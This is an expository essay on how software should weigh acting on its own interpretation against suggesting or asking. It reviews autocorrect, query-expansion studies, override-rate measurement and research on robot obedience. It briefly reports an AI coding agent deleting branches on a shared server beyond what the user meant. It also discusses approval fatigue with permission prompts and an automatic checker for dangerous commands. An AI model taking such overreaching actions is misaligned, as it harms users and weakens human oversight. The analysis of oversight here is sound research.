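People have to read a suggestion before they can ignore it, but the formula assigns no penalty to wrong suggestions. In *A Cost–Benefit Study of Text Entry Suggestion Interaction* (2016), people copied text with suggestions that appeared always, never, or only above a probability threshold. Showing suggestions more readily saved keystrokes, and people preferred it, but attending to the suggestions slowed typing on average. Asking a question can do more harm than offering a suggestion. *Simulating and Modeling the Risk of Conversational Search* (2022) concludes from simulations that irrelevant clarifying questions are as bad as imperfect answers, and often worse.

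When reading a suggestion takes time, Horvitz's lower threshold applies again, and below it the system should carry out the instruction and offer nothing. The threshold depends on how much work a good suggestion saves. *Analysing Mixed Initiatives and Search Strategies during Conversational Search* (Aliannejadi, Kanoulas and colleagues, 2021) timed 81 crowd workers, who took an average of 29.3 seconds to type a query and 8.3 seconds to answer a question or pick a suggestion. Retyping therefore takes about 3.5 times as long as accepting a suggestion. If reading a suggestion takes 5% as long as accepting one, the suggestion is worth showing when the probability that it is right is above 2%. If reading takes 50% as long, the threshold rises to 20%.

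Some users also miss suggestions, as Google found with its "Did you mean" link. If a fifth of the people who need a correction miss the link and have to retype, the average effort required by a right suggestion rises from 1 to 1.5. The threshold for disclosed action then falls from 0.925 to 0.89. So Google had some reason to start correcting queries automatically even if its guesses had not improved.

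Phone keyboards are a rare case where we can put measured values into the formula. In *The Effects of Predictive Features of Mobile Keyboards*, Alharbi, Stuerzlinger and Putze (2020) had 150 people copy 4,500 phrases on their own phones, using a specially built autocorrect and suggestion bar. Of 1,238 autocorrections, 93% were right. Users left 36% of the wrong ones unfixed, either because they didn't notice them or didn't bother, and fixing one took 5.5 seconds on average. Words picked from the suggestion bar took about 2.1 seconds longer than the average word.

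On these figures, users would lose about 1.9 seconds per correction (0.93 × 2.1) if every correction were offered as a suggestion. Autocorrect would be just as bad if an uncorrected mistake did as much harm as losing about 67 seconds, and better if the harm were smaller. Autocorrect therefore seems reasonable for a message to a friend, but not for a prescription or a bank transfer. The estimate is rough because it rests on fewer than 100 wrong autocorrections, people picked suggestions mostly for longer words, and nobody had a personal stake in the phrases they copied. Many of the mistakes involved names, such as "Dowd" and "Omaha", so some users would be harmed more than others.

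Small changes in the effort or harm involved can also change which approach is best. Aliannejadi and colleagues simulated more than 12 million search sessions and found that clarifying questions worked better before the results and suggestions after them. When they doubled the effort of responding to the system, suggestions could become worse than none. Azzopardi, Aliannejadi and Kanoulas (2022), in *Towards Building Economic Models of Conversational Search*, warn that models like these describe an average over many sessions, and that researchers still have to estimate the parameters for each setting. Harm is probably the hardest to measure, because users cannot report a mistake they never noticed.

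### When the probability is wrong

An overconfident system will act when it should make a suggestion. With the illustrative costs above, a system as overconfident as GPT-5.6 Sol, with 98% confidence and 82% accuracy, would make disclosed changes because its confidence is above the 92.5% threshold. At its actual accuracy, each change would cost 2.14 on average, compared with 0.82 for a suggestion.

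*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) tested whether AI models could apply such a rule. A simulated robot had failed at a task, and the model controlling it could act on its own diagnosis or ask a person what had gone wrong. The penalty was 1 for a correct repair and 3 for a question, and a wrong repair added 10. The person's answer was right 80% of the time. With these penalties, the robot should ask if its diagnosis has less than a 59% chance of being right. That threshold rises to 82% if the penalty for a question is only 1, and the robot should never ask if the penalty is 10.

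None of the six open models adjusted how often it asked in line with the cost. Their stated confidence wasn't a useful guide either. On one kind of failure, one model reported a confidence of 50 every time, and another reported 100 even when its answer was "cannot be determined". When Pathak and Krishna told the second model to ask only if its confidence was below the threshold, it rarely asked, although asking was the better choice. They recommend using each model's measured accuracy to decide whether to ask. The models were fairly small, so larger ones might do better. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) and *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) develop cost-based rules for software agents.

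### Inferred preferences and obedience

A system can also be wrong because it misunderstands what its user cares about. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) analyses this problem mathematically, using "robot" to mean any autonomous system. In its model, a person repeatedly orders a robot to take an action. The person knows their own preferences but sometimes gives an order that doesn't serve those preferences. The robot has to infer the preferences from the orders, and can obey or do something else.

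Each action has several features, and its value to the person is the sum of those features, each multiplied by a weight. The weights represent the person's preferences. The person is "noisily rational", which means they order better actions more often:

P(order a) ∝ exp(value of a / β)

The person almost always orders the best action when β is close to zero, and orders more or less at random when it is very large. Milli and colleagues define the robot's "autonomy advantage" as the average extra value the person gets when the robot acts on its inferences instead of following the order.

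If the robot's model of the person is correct, the best policy is to average over the preferences the person might have, given their orders so far, and take the best action for that average. This policy's autonomy advantage is never negative, because obeying is always one of the robot's options, so choosing the best option on the evidence can't do worse on average than always obeying. A robot following this policy always obeys only if the person never makes mistakes. An error-prone person eventually gains more from the robot's independence, although the robot takes longer to learn their preferences because their orders are less reliable.

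This can go badly wrong if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. Imagine a coffee machine that assumes its owner cares only about strength, and scores the strength of weak, medium and strong coffee as −1, 0 and 1. A positive weight on strength makes strong coffee best and a negative weight makes weak coffee best, so no weight makes medium the single best choice. An owner who likes the flavour of the medium coffee could order it every morning and never get it, because the machine would treat each order as a mistake.

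In simulations by Milli and colleagues, leaving features out of the robot's model of what the person cares about could make the autonomy advantage negative, meaning the person would have been better off with a robot that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features made the robot more obedient, and the person still did better than with an always-obedient robot. Designers who are unsure what users care about should therefore include too many features in the system's model rather than too few.

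Milli and colleagues also propose a way to detect a bad model. The robot obeys at first, for ten orders in their simulation. After each order, it infers which preferences would make that order most likely and checks whether the order is the best action under them. With a good model, the order nearly always passes. If many orders fail, as the medium coffee would, the model is probably missing something and the robot should go on obeying. This helped when the model was missing features and did no harm otherwise. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should "err on the side of obedience" for now.

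A recent experiment suggests that inference helps some people more than others. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), people chose between lotteries, then wrote a prompt describing their preferences to an AI agent that would choose for them. One agent received the prompt and another received their 13 earlier choices. The earlier choices worked better for about half the subjects, the prompt worked better for a quarter, and the two did equally well for the remaining quarter. The prompts described general preferences rather than giving specific orders, so the experiment tests the theory only indirectly.

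Milli and colleagues compare a robot that carries out orders literally with one that acts on a different reading of them. Their robot cannot suggest its reading first, so a person with unusual preferences has no chance to correct it before it acts. Their measure also depends only on which action the robot takes, so it counts no loss to a person who is overruled if the result is good.

### Being overruled as a cost or a wrong

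Many people seem to mind losing a decision, even when it makes no difference to the result. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) found that a large majority of their experimental subjects valued the right to decide beyond its practical benefit. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) reports a similar result in France and Japan, and identifies a desire for self-reliance as the only significant motive.

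The cost model can include this, but the effect depends on when people mind being overruled. Suppose being overruled costs 0.5. If people mind only when the system is wrong, the threshold for disclosed action barely changes, from 0.925 to 0.927. If they mind every time, it rises to 0.964. A correct disclosed change saves 0.95, so if they mind every time by more than that, the system should always make a suggestion, however accurate it is. Most people probably won't feel this strongly about a corrected typo, but they may about a rewritten letter.

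Some philosophers would say that overruling people can be wrong even if they don't mind. Cholbi argues in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers* that paternalism is wrong because it replaces a person's judgment about what to pursue, or how to pursue it, with someone else's. This matters most for silent reinterpretation. A user who never finds out can't be annoyed, so the cost model records no loss even though someone else made the decision for them.

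Correcting "aiprt" to "airport" doesn't seem to be a wrong of this kind, since the user never chose "aiprt". Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* distinguishes judging people mistaken by their own standards from judging them mistaken by an outside standard. A spelling correction applies the user's own standard, while a search engine that answered a request for cigarette prices with advice on quitting would usually apply an outside one. But Ben-Moshe counts a person's "ideal" self as part of their own point of view, so the engine's designers might reply that smokers would, on reflection, prefer the advice. Such arguments are hard to check against what the user typed.

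Soft paternalists accept interference only to find out whether someone is acting voluntarily and knows the relevant facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with John Stuart Mill's example of a person about to walk across a damaged bridge. If we can't warn them, perhaps because we don't share a language, we may stop them long enough to find out whether they know about the danger. A search engine or an AI assistant can nearly always tell the user what it thinks they meant, so this argument supports asking or suggesting much more strongly than silent reinterpretation.

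Tang and colleagues treat permission as a condition that a system must meet before it weighs an action's benefits and drawbacks. The system may ask for authorization, but it may not act without it, however useful the action might be. They also rule out any action with too high a chance of severe loss. The system may not infer permission from behaviour, even if the user has accepted similar actions before. A programmer who chose DWIM's TRUSTING mode had given permission for most automatic corrections, but someone who has never clicked "search instead" has not given permission by leaving it alone.

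## Do people choose better than the system? Experiments on query expansion

A suggestion helps only if the user can tell whether it is right. Most people who typed "aiprt" will recognize "airport" as what they meant, but extra search terms proposed by a search engine are harder to judge. Someone researching food and drug law would have to predict whether adding "regulate" will bring up better documents, which depends on the document collection and the ranking formula as well as on what the person wants. Since the 1990s, researchers have compared people's choices of such terms with a program's.

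### How query expansion works

People often search with different words from those used in the documents they need. A search for "food drug law" can miss an article about how the FDA, the American agency responsible for food and drugs, regulates a product. Query expansion adds terms to the query to try to match such documents.

Relevance feedback is a classic source of extra query terms. The user runs a search and marks the documents that look useful. The program then finds words typical of those documents, adds the best ones to the query and searches again. It may also give more weight to words from the original query that appear in the marked documents. In pseudo-relevance feedback, the user marks nothing. Hearst (2009) explains in *Query Reformulation* that the program instead treats its own top results as relevant and takes terms from them. If those results aren't relevant, the new terms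 can pull the search away from the user's topic, which researchers call query drift.

*Bridging Language Gaps* (2025), a survey of searching across languages, distinguishes automatic expansion, which needs no input from the user, from interactive expansion, where the user chooses from terms the system suggests. Interactive expansion is a suggested reinterpretation, while automatic expansion is disclosed if the user can see the added terms and silent if not.

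To compare them, researchers need to measure how good a list of results is. Precision is the share of retrieved documents that are relevant, and recall is the share of all relevant documents that the search retrieves. Average precision combines the two by averaging the precision at each relevant document in the ranking. If a collection has two relevant documents and the engine ranks them first and fourth, the precisions are 1/1 and 2/4, so the average precision is 0.75.

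The choice of terms can greatly change this score. *Adapting information retrieval systems to user queries* (Kumaran and Allan, 2008) gives the example of "food drug law", which scored 0.110 in the test collection. Adding 25 terms from pseudo-relevance feedback raised the score to 0.145. Adding only three of those terms, "regulate", "food" and "fda", raised it to 0.430, while adding "product", "section", "act", "information" and "under" lowered it to 0.038. A good selection of terms could therefore work far better than a program that adds everything, though a poor selection could be worse than leaving the query alone.

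### Hidden, visible and editable terms

Jürgen Koenemann and Nicholas Belkin of Rutgers University ran the best-known experiment on giving people this choice. *Supporting Interactive Information Retrieval Through Relevance Feedback* (Koenemann, 1996) describes how 64 complete novices searched 75,000 Wall Street Journal articles with the INQUERY search engine, with 20 minutes for each of two searches. Everyone used a baseline version without relevance feedback for one search. For the other, a control group used the baseline again, and the rest used one of three versions with relevance feedback.

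In all three feedback versions, users marked relevant documents. The opaque version added the resulting terms without showing them, the transparent version added and displayed them, and the penetrable version let users edit the list of terms. Baeza-Yates and Ribeiro-Neto (1999) report the results in *Studies of User Interaction with Relevance Feedback Systems*, part of their textbook on information retrieval.

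| Version | Nearest form of reinterpretation | Precision | Average rounds of searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | None | Lowest | 8.2 |
| Opaque | Silent | In between | 7.7 |
| Transparent | Disclosed | In between | 8.8 |
| Penetrable | Suggested | Highest | 5.8 |

The penetrable group, who could edit the terms, achieved significantly better precision than the control group in significantly fewer rounds. Search times did not differ significantly, so the penetrable group probably spent longer on each round.

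All participants preferred relevance feedback to the baseline, and several said they liked the "lazy" approach of picking suggested terms instead of thinking of their own.

Surprisingly, the transparent group needed more rounds than people with no feedback, even though they saw exactly what the program had added. They may have seen terms they disliked and run further searches to undo their effects. If so, a notice that only reports a change may give people extra work without giving them a way to act on what they learn. The transparent version therefore only partly matches disclosed reinterpretation, which includes a way back to the original.

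The opaque version isn't a perfect match for silent reinterpretation either. Its users, like those in the other feedback groups, had marked between 11 and 14 documents on average, so they knew that the program would use their judgments somehow. When a search engine quietly adds related words to an ordinary query, the user hasn't asked for anything of the kind.

The experiment is also better evidence for relevance feedback than for user choice. The significant difference in precision was between penetrable feedback and no feedback, and the opaque and transparent versions gave some of the same benefit. The clearest benefit of choice was that users needed fewer rounds. Even so, complete novices who controlled the terms did at least as well as the automatic versions, which was not certain in advance.

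### Potential gains and actual choices

A year later, in *The Potential and Actual Effectiveness of Interactive Query Expansion*, Magennis and van Rijsbergen (1997) compared what a perfect chooser could achieve with what people do achieve. They estimated the potential using combinations of the top 20 terms suggested by an automatic method. Interactive expansion could beat automatic expansion, but it did not when inexperienced searchers chose the terms.

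In *Re-examining the potential effectiveness of interactive query expansion* (2003), Ian Ruthven simulated every decision a searcher could make about a list of 15 suggested terms. Each term can be added or left out, so there are 2<sup>15</sup>, or 32,768, possible decisions for each query, including adding nothing. He compared the best decisions with adding terms automatically. The best combinations did very well, but real searchers were less likely than the system to make good decisions, and simple instructions did not necessarily help them.

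Simulations like these find the best combination by checking each one's results against a list of relevant documents, which no searcher has. The gain from the best combination is therefore a very generous upper limit on what a person could gain by choosing.

Kumaran and Allan found that automatic selection falls well short of the same limit. They took queries that pseudo-relevance feedback had already expanded and asked whether a program could pick a better, smaller set of terms by favouring words that often occur near one another.

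| Terms added | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| All terms from pseudo-relevance feedback | 0.261 |
| The program's first choice of a smaller set | 0.268 |
| The best of the program's top ten sets | 0.289 |
| The best set of ten from the top 25 terms | 0.341 |

The program's first choice was barely an improvement, but its top ten often included a better one. It did worse at shortening long queries, where its first choices scored between 0.170 and 0.182, compared with 0.243 for the unchanged query. The best of its top ten scored between 0.278 and 0.296. Suggesting options to the user seems ideal when a program can produce a good shortlist but can't identify the best option on it.

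Kumaran and Allan therefore gave the shortlists to 12 people, who each worked through short and long versions of 50 queries. For every query they saw ten options, each with a snippet from the document it would rank first, and they could reject all ten. With the long queries, every participant's choices improved average precision. On the long queries where participants chose an option, the mean rose from 0.178 to 0.203, about a third of the possible improvement.

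With the short queries, where the options were sets of terms to add, participants chose an option only half the time. When they did, their choice beat automatic expansion in 171 of 302 cases (57%). Average precision went up for six of the 12 participants and down for the other six, but the share of relevant documents among the first five results rose for 11 and stayed the same for the twelfth.

Participants put in a lot of effort for a small gain. The average participant spent 39 seconds on each short query, longer than the 29 seconds that Aliannejadi and colleagues' crowd workers took to type a query from scratch. Kumaran and Allan also calculated that for about 150 of 249 queries, even the best option on the list would make little or no difference. They recommended predicting when a choice is worth offering, much as Horvitz's LookOut did not offer help when it was unlikely to be welcome.

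### A second look at user control

Vakkari, Jones and colleagues (2004) concluded in favour of interactive expansion in *Query exhaustivity, relevance feedback and search success*. They had 26 students at City University in London, split into two groups, search for documents on four topics, with 20 minutes for each. Both groups marked relevant documents. The program then added its 15 best terms to the automatic group's queries, while the interactive group could remove any of the 15 they didn't want. After the initial search, the interactive group found an average of 4.0 additional relevant documents and the automatic group found 2.1, a statistically significant difference.

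However, the groups differed before any expansion. In the initial search, people in the interactive group typed 5.8 terms on average and those in the automatic group typed 4.6. The interactive group also continued beyond the first expansion much more often, in 29 of 43 searches compared with 11 of 41 in the automatic group. In that first expansion, the interactive group found an average of 2.1 relevant documents and the automatic group 1.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

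When Vakkari and colleagues analysed several factors together, the type of expansion no longer had a significant effect. The only significant factor was how much of the topic the user's query covered. For a topic about damage to the eyes from ultraviolet light, for example, a complete query needed a term for the damage and another for its cause. Together, the factors explained only about a tenth of the variation in success, so this analysis doesn't rule out a benefit from choice, but it does make the headline result much less secure.

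Vakkari and colleagues also found that some users removed too many suggested terms. People whose queries covered the topic well did better when they could edit the list. Among people with incomplete queries who had marked good documents, automatic expansion did slightly better than editing by hand. Those who edited the list in this situation deleted about eight of the suggested terms, compared with five or six in other situations, and sometimes lost an entire aspect of the topic. This comparison rests on only 13 searches, but it is plausible that someone who has left part of a topic out of a query may not recognize a term for the missing part as useful.

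Earlier studies reviewed by Vakkari and colleagues disagree about when suggestions help. In 2000, Fowkes and Beaulieu had 24 students search on six topics and found that interactive expansion worked better for complex topics and automatic expansion for simple ones. In a 1996 study of 45 users, Brajnik and colleagues found that suggestions helped with an easier topic but not a difficult one. The researchers may have meant different things by difficulty. A topic can be hard because the user doesn't know what to search for, or because it is hard to tell whether a document is relevant.

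Hancock-Beaulieu, Fieldhouse and Do (1995), in *An Evaluation of Interactive Query Expansion in an Online Library Catalogue*, tested interactive expansion in a graphical catalogue laid out like a board game. Fewer people used it than had used automatic expansion in earlier tests, and it retrieved relevant books less effectively. The number of suggested terms and the way the catalogue presented them contributed to this. Baeza-Yates and Ribeiro-Neto also note that users often marked only one relevant book, although the system worked best with several. Because the earlier tests used a different interface, the comparison can't show how much of the failure was due to letting people choose.

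### Relevant results at the top of the list

*Evaluating Sources of Query Expansion Terms* (Fu and Kelly, 2006) compared people with the system on the same queries. Twenty undergraduates wrote an initial query for each of ten topics, then read 20 sentences from documents the system had retrieved and typed in any further terms they thought would help. Fu and Kelly sorted these into terms the system would have suggested anyway, other terms from the sentences, and terms the students had come up with themselves. They then ran the queries with each group of terms added.

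The experiments used two measures, precision at 10 and R-precision. Precision at 10 is the share of relevant documents among the first ten results. R-precision is the same share calculated over as many results as there are relevant documents for the topic. If a topic has 100 relevant documents, R-precision is the share of relevant documents in the first 100 results.

| Terms added to the user's query | R-precision | Precision at 10 |
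|---|---|---|
| None | 0.199 | 0.339 |
| The system's top 20 terms | 0.260 | 0.428 |
| System terms that the user also chose | 0.244 | 0.455 |
| Other terms from the sentences | 0.171 | 0.338 |
| The user's own terms | 0.152 | 0.274 |

Automatic expansion gave the best results over the longer list. At the top of the list, the best results came from the terms that the system and the user agreed on, about seven per query. Fu and Kelly conclude that searchers who want precise results need a say over the terms the system suggests. That conclusion is too strong, since the difference between 0.455 and 0.428 was not statistically significant and amounts to about one extra relevant document in every four searches.

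The difference between choosing terms and inventing them is much larger. Adding the students' own terms made the results worse than leaving the query alone. This is a problem for any system that asks users to say more when a query is unclear. In this experiment, the additional words helped only when the system would have suggested them too, perhaps because relevant documents contained those words.

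Kumaran and Allan found the same pattern with a different method. Their participants improved the first five results without improving average precision on short queries. Kumaran and Allan suggest that the snippets were responsible. Each snippet came from the document that an option would rank first, so a user who picked an option with a relevant snippet almost guaranteed a relevant first result but learned little about the document ranked 50th.

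### What users can judge

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from what they asked people to judge. People know what they want to find, but not which words will make a particular engine find it. Kumaran and Allan's best example is the query "Define Argentine and British international relations", which scored 0.424. The best version, "Britain Argentina", scored 0.626. Hardly anyone interested in international relations would think to remove "international relations" to improve the search. The shorter query is a worse statement of what the user wants, so a person choosing on that basis would be right to reject it.

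Rewording a query to improve retrieval is therefore different from changing what the user is looking for. If an engine drops "international relations" to find better documents about international relations, the user's aim is the same, and their opinion of the new wording is weak evidence of whether it works. But if the engine drops the words on the assumption that the user wants a general comparison of the two countries, the user's opinion is the best evidence available of whether that assumption is right. The two changes can look identical, both to the user and in the engine's records.

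Users can judge a query's results more easily than its wording. This probably explains why snippets were useful to Kumaran and Allan's participants, and why bare lists of terms have had mixed results. In a pilot with one person and 30 queries, snippets also worked better than longer passages. On the 19 queries for which the person made a selection with both, average precision was 0.348 with snippets and 0.296 with passages. A search engine that suggests a different interpretation could show the best result for that interpretation as well as the new query.

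Some suggested terms go beyond what the user had in mind. *Interactive query expansion*, a study of real users' choices, found that 34% of the terms users considered best had no identifiable relationship to any word in their query, and that many of the chosen terms represented new ideas. Adding such a term automatically can't be justified as carrying out what the user meant, because they hadn't thought of it. If the system suggests the term instead, the user can make it part of their request by accepting it.

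The experiments also differ in what they counted as success. A lawyer who must find every relevant precedent needs high recall and should worry about deleting a useful term. Someone who wants one good article only needs a relevant document near the top. Automatic expansion tends to suit the lawyer better, while user selection tends to suit the casual reader. Most of the classic experiments asked people to find as many relevant documents as possible, so they probably understate the value of letting users choose terms in ordinary web search.

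They may also overstate how willing people are to choose. Hearst reports that search engines rarely adopted relevance feedback, and considers the effort of marking documents the most likely reason. People were more receptive to suggestions they could accept with a single click. When the search engine AltaVista showed some 8,000 users up to 12 related terms beside their results, people used them in a quarter of the sessions in which they refined their searches. But these users were no more likely than a control group to end up clicking on a result. Another experiment, with 54 participants, tested an interface that displayed 40 or more suggestions and withheld the results until the user had chosen. It improved precision, but was slower and more mentally demanding.

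### Language models as query writers

A language model can expand a query automatically by writing a short passage that might answer it and adding the whole passage to the search, rather than taking terms from documents. In *A Reproducibility Study of LLM-Based Query Reformulation*, Bigdeli, Incesu and colleagues (2026) tested ten such methods under identical conditions on nine collections. They used large and small versions of GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5, which were no longer leading models by 2026.

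Several rewriting methods reliably improved results with BM25, a standard formula that matches the words in a query with the words in documents. The gains often shrank or turned into losses when Bigdeli and colleagues sent the same rewritten queries to two newer kinds of engine. One already adds related terms, and the other compares numerical representations of meaning, so extra words may be redundant or harmful. Larger models did not always write better queries. *Route Me If You Can* (2026) therefore treats choosing a rewrite as a separate problem for each query.

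This makes a person's task harder than it was in 1996, because to predict whether a rewrite will help, they would have to know what kind of engine will receive it. It also means the system can't assume that its own rewriting helps. These tests score only whether the results match a fixed description of the topic, so they can't detect a rewrite that finds excellent documents about something the user didn't mean.

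Conversational AI systems now write many of their own search queries. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) traced where the new terms came from. In the first search of a series, about 80% appeared in the conversation history and 30% in the user's latest message, with some in both. Later queries drew increasingly on the results of earlier searches and became more specific about dates, places and names. This resembles pseudo-relevance feedback and has the same weakness. If an early search finds the wrong person or company, later searches may collect more details about that person or company.

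Nobody seems to have repeated Koenemann and Belkin's experiment with a language model supplying the terms. *From Intention To Implementation* (2024) makes the closest recent comparison. It had a language model and three people each write five queries for a series of biomedical research objectives. The model's queries found more useful papers and datasets for most objectives, and the people did slightly better on a few. For one objective, the model found an average of six useful datasets, while one person found one and the other two found none. With so few people this is weak evidence, but it fits Fu and Kelly's finding that users are poor at inventing terms. The comparison didn't test whether the same three people could have improved the model's queries by choosing among them.

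A recent study outside search suggests that people want to see what a system has changed even when they like the result. In *Mutable Transcripts* (2026), participants used an AI system that rewrote the earlier turns of a conversation to remove clutter. Most comments were positive, and people often found the rewritten conversations easier to reread. But several worried that they could no longer recover the original or compare it with the new version, and some asked to see the differences or a version history. The transparent version of INQUERY showed users what it had added, but these participants also wanted to be able to recover the original.

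## What override rates measure and what they miss

In an experiment on query expansion, researchers can check the results against a list of relevant documents. A company running a live search engine or phone keyboard has no such list, because it doesn't know what each user meant. But if it shows users when it changes what they typed, it can count how often they undo the change. If an engine corrects 1,000 queries and users click "search instead" 20 times, its override rate is 2%.

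It is tempting to conclude that the other 98% of the corrections were right. But a wrong correction enters the count only if the user notices it and bothers to undo it:

override rate = share wrong × chance of noticing × chance of undoing once noticed

Suppose users notice half of the wrong corrections and undo half of those they notice. They then override only a quarter of the wrong ones, so an override rate of 2% means that 8% of the corrections were wrong. Of the 80 mistakes in 1,000 corrections, 60 go uncounted. The same 2% could also mean something much better or much worse:

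| Share of wrong corrections that users override | Share of corrections that were wrong |
|---|---|
| 80% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 4% |
| 25% | 8% |
| 10% | 20% |

Mistaking the override rate for the error rate can lead a designer to correct queries automatically when suggestions would be better. With the illustrative figures used earlier, correcting a query and showing a notice was better than making a suggestion if fewer than 7.5% of corrections were wrong. The 2% override rate is under that limit, but the true error rate of 8% is over it. The limit should also be lower, because it assumed that users would undo 80% of mistakes. If they undo only a quarter, it falls to about 2.4%.

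The formula assumes that nobody overrides a correction that was right. Some people will, perhaps out of curiosity or because they have changed their minds. If users also override 0.5% of the right corrections, an override rate of 2% means that about 6% of all corrections were wrong, rather than 8%.

Changes in the rate are hard to interpret too. If a redesign makes users half as likely to notice a mistake, a 2% override rate falls to 1% even though the corrections are no better. The mistakes users catch are also unrepresentative of the rest. *Mobile Keyboard Input Decoding with Finite-State Transducers* (2017), a paper on Google's phone keyboard, gives the example of a keyboard changing "you're far" to "you're fat". The new sentence makes sense, so someone typing quickly is more likely to miss it than a change that produces nonsense.

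### Silent changes leave little to count

Silent changes have no undo link, so the override rate is close to zero whether 1% or 50% of the changes are wrong. Some users will put their query in quotation marks and try again, and others will give up, but neither counts as an override.

Bing used "recourse links" to tell users that it had altered their query and let them turn the alterations off. Ramsey's *To Err is Human* explains that Bing removed these links where it was very confident that they added little value or distracted users. This made some alterations harder to count through overrides. In a search for "define interesting", for example, Bing also looked for "definition", and Ramsey considered the link unnecessary. But Ramsey also mentions that the links had exposed "embarrassing alterations", some of them off-topic, which users would have had good reason to undo.

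Bing kept the links where it estimated some chance that the user didn't want the change. This is reasonable if its confidence is accurate, but Bing can no longer check this from overrides. The override rate on the remaining links is also misleading. These links are on Bing's less certain changes, so users may override a larger share of them even if Bing's guesses haven't got worse.

Clicks on a link back to the original query are not always a useful measure of whether a correction was wrong. Wikipedia's search engine replaced a query only when the original found nothing, yet it still offered to "search instead" for the original. According to a task on Wikimedia Phabricator, the public task tracker for Wikipedia's software, clicking this link always led to an empty page. A click would therefore have shown only that someone wanted to check the original.

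### Published rates

No search engine seems to have published its override rate. Google, Bing and Yandex have described ways to return to the original query, such as Yandex's "Cancel" link under the search bar, but they don't report how often people use them. Most published figures measure how often people accept suggestions.

Hearst wrote in 2009 that nobody had published large-scale statistics on the use of spelling suggestions, and cited two smaller pieces of evidence. In a 2006 presentation, Russell reported that 33% of people who reformulated a two-word query used the spelling suggestion, compared with 5% for three-word queries. Hargittai's in-person study of 100 people searching the web, also published in 2006, found that none of the 37 who made an error while using Google clicked on the correction.

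These results seem to conflict. Hearst suggests that Hargittai may have had too few participants, or that they may have made their errors in longer queries. The studies also counted different people, since Russell's percentages cover only those who changed their query, while Hargittai included those who overlooked both the mistake and the link. Even so, zero out of 37 is weak evidence that people never click, since the true rate could be up to about 8%.

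Wikipedia's developers could have added a much larger sample. They had started recording how people used "Did you mean", and the Wikimedia Phabricator task *Perform analysis of how often the "Did you mean" suggestions are actually used* proposed checking their assumption that users liked the feature. The team dropped the work after it stalled for over a month, and one developer remarked that they had spent more time discussing the analysis than doing it.

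More figures exist for suggestions that add or replace search terms. Hearst reports that people used Yahoo's search assistant about 6% of the time, and that suggestions accounted for 8.4% of queries on the search engine Dogpile in 2005. The Dogpile researchers did not report how many queries came with suggestions, so 8.4% is not an acceptance rate. Mitra, Shokouhi and colleagues (2014) observed in *On User Interactions with Query Auto-Completion* that researchers had published little about how people used suggestions that appear during typing, even though these were widely adopted.

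Hienert, Schaer and colleagues (2011), in *A Novel Combined Term Suggestion Service for Domain-Specific Digital Libraries*, compared four sets of search suggestions on Sowiport, a German social-science portal. Each set stayed in place until 1,000 different visitors had used the search. People picked a suggestion in 2.9% of searches when the terms came from a collection of linked thesauri, 7.1% when they came from other users' searches, 9% when they came from a social-science thesaurus, and 14.1% when that thesaurus was combined with statistically related terms. Uptake depended heavily on what the portal suggested, although the four groups of visitors also came at different times.

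Hienert and colleagues also report that 50.9% of users took up suggestions from the combined service. This figure is probably too high, because they divided 509 selections by 1,000 visitors, so a visitor who picked three suggestions counted three times. About 14% of selections from the combined service didn't change the search, because the user had already typed the full term. More than half only completed a word, which saves typing but may not involve much reinterpretation.

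Phone keyboards produce far more data, but Google's main published measure, the "Words Modified Ratio", is not an override rate either. *Spatial model personalization in Gboard* (Sivek and Riley, 2022) defines it as the share of words that people change after entering them. It includes reversed autocorrections, but also ordinary typos and words that people replace after thinking of a better one. It leaves out mistakes that users miss or decide not to fix. Sivek and Riley could not separate these cases because, for privacy reasons, Google never saw what people typed. Each version they tested covered at least 90 million words, and more data of the same kind would not solve the problem.

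In a copying task, researchers know the intended text, so they can measure the mistakes that overrides miss. If people in the phone keyboard experiment by Alharbi and colleagues left the correct autocorrections alone, the override rate was about 4.5%, which understates the error rate of 7% by roughly a third. The gap is probably larger in everyday typing, because the participants had the correct phrase in front of them and saw a running average of their own error rate.

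### Approvals without reading

People may accept suggestions without reading them, so a high acceptance rate can mean either that the system guesses well or that users have stopped checking.

The best recent evidence concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In manual mode, it asks for permission before running commands or modifying files, which gives the user a chance to catch a misunderstanding. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program's code). The agent issued a command to delete branches on a shared server, although the user may have meant only those on their own computer.

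Anthropic reported in that article that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. Neither number proves that people were careless, since most of the commands were probably safe and routine.

Anthropic tested whether people would notice a dangerous command. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. An automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

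The testers may have been less careful than ordinary users because they were working in a test environment, with none of their own projects at risk. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to make the automatic checker the default. But neither point easily explains the decline over a session, which fits what Anthropic calls "approval fatigue".

The testers' results can't be combined with the rejection rate in ordinary use, where users reject 3% of permission prompts. If those users also caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands and rejected nothing else, 22% of all commands would have to be dangerous, which is implausibly high. Users must be more attentive to their own projects, reject many commands for other reasons, or both.

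Users are much more critical of plans, in which Claude Code describes what it intends to do before starting, and reject 39% of them. A rejected plan may only need a small change, so this doesn't mean that 39% were based on misunderstandings. But comparing a plan with what you wanted is much easier than working out the effects of a command. The query expansion experiments similarly suggested that people judge aims better than search terms. A system that needs approval for its interpretation of a task should probably ask about the plan once instead of relying on 50 permission prompts.

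Approval rates also leave out people who have stopped seeing the prompts. By June 2026, 62% of users had turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks turned off.

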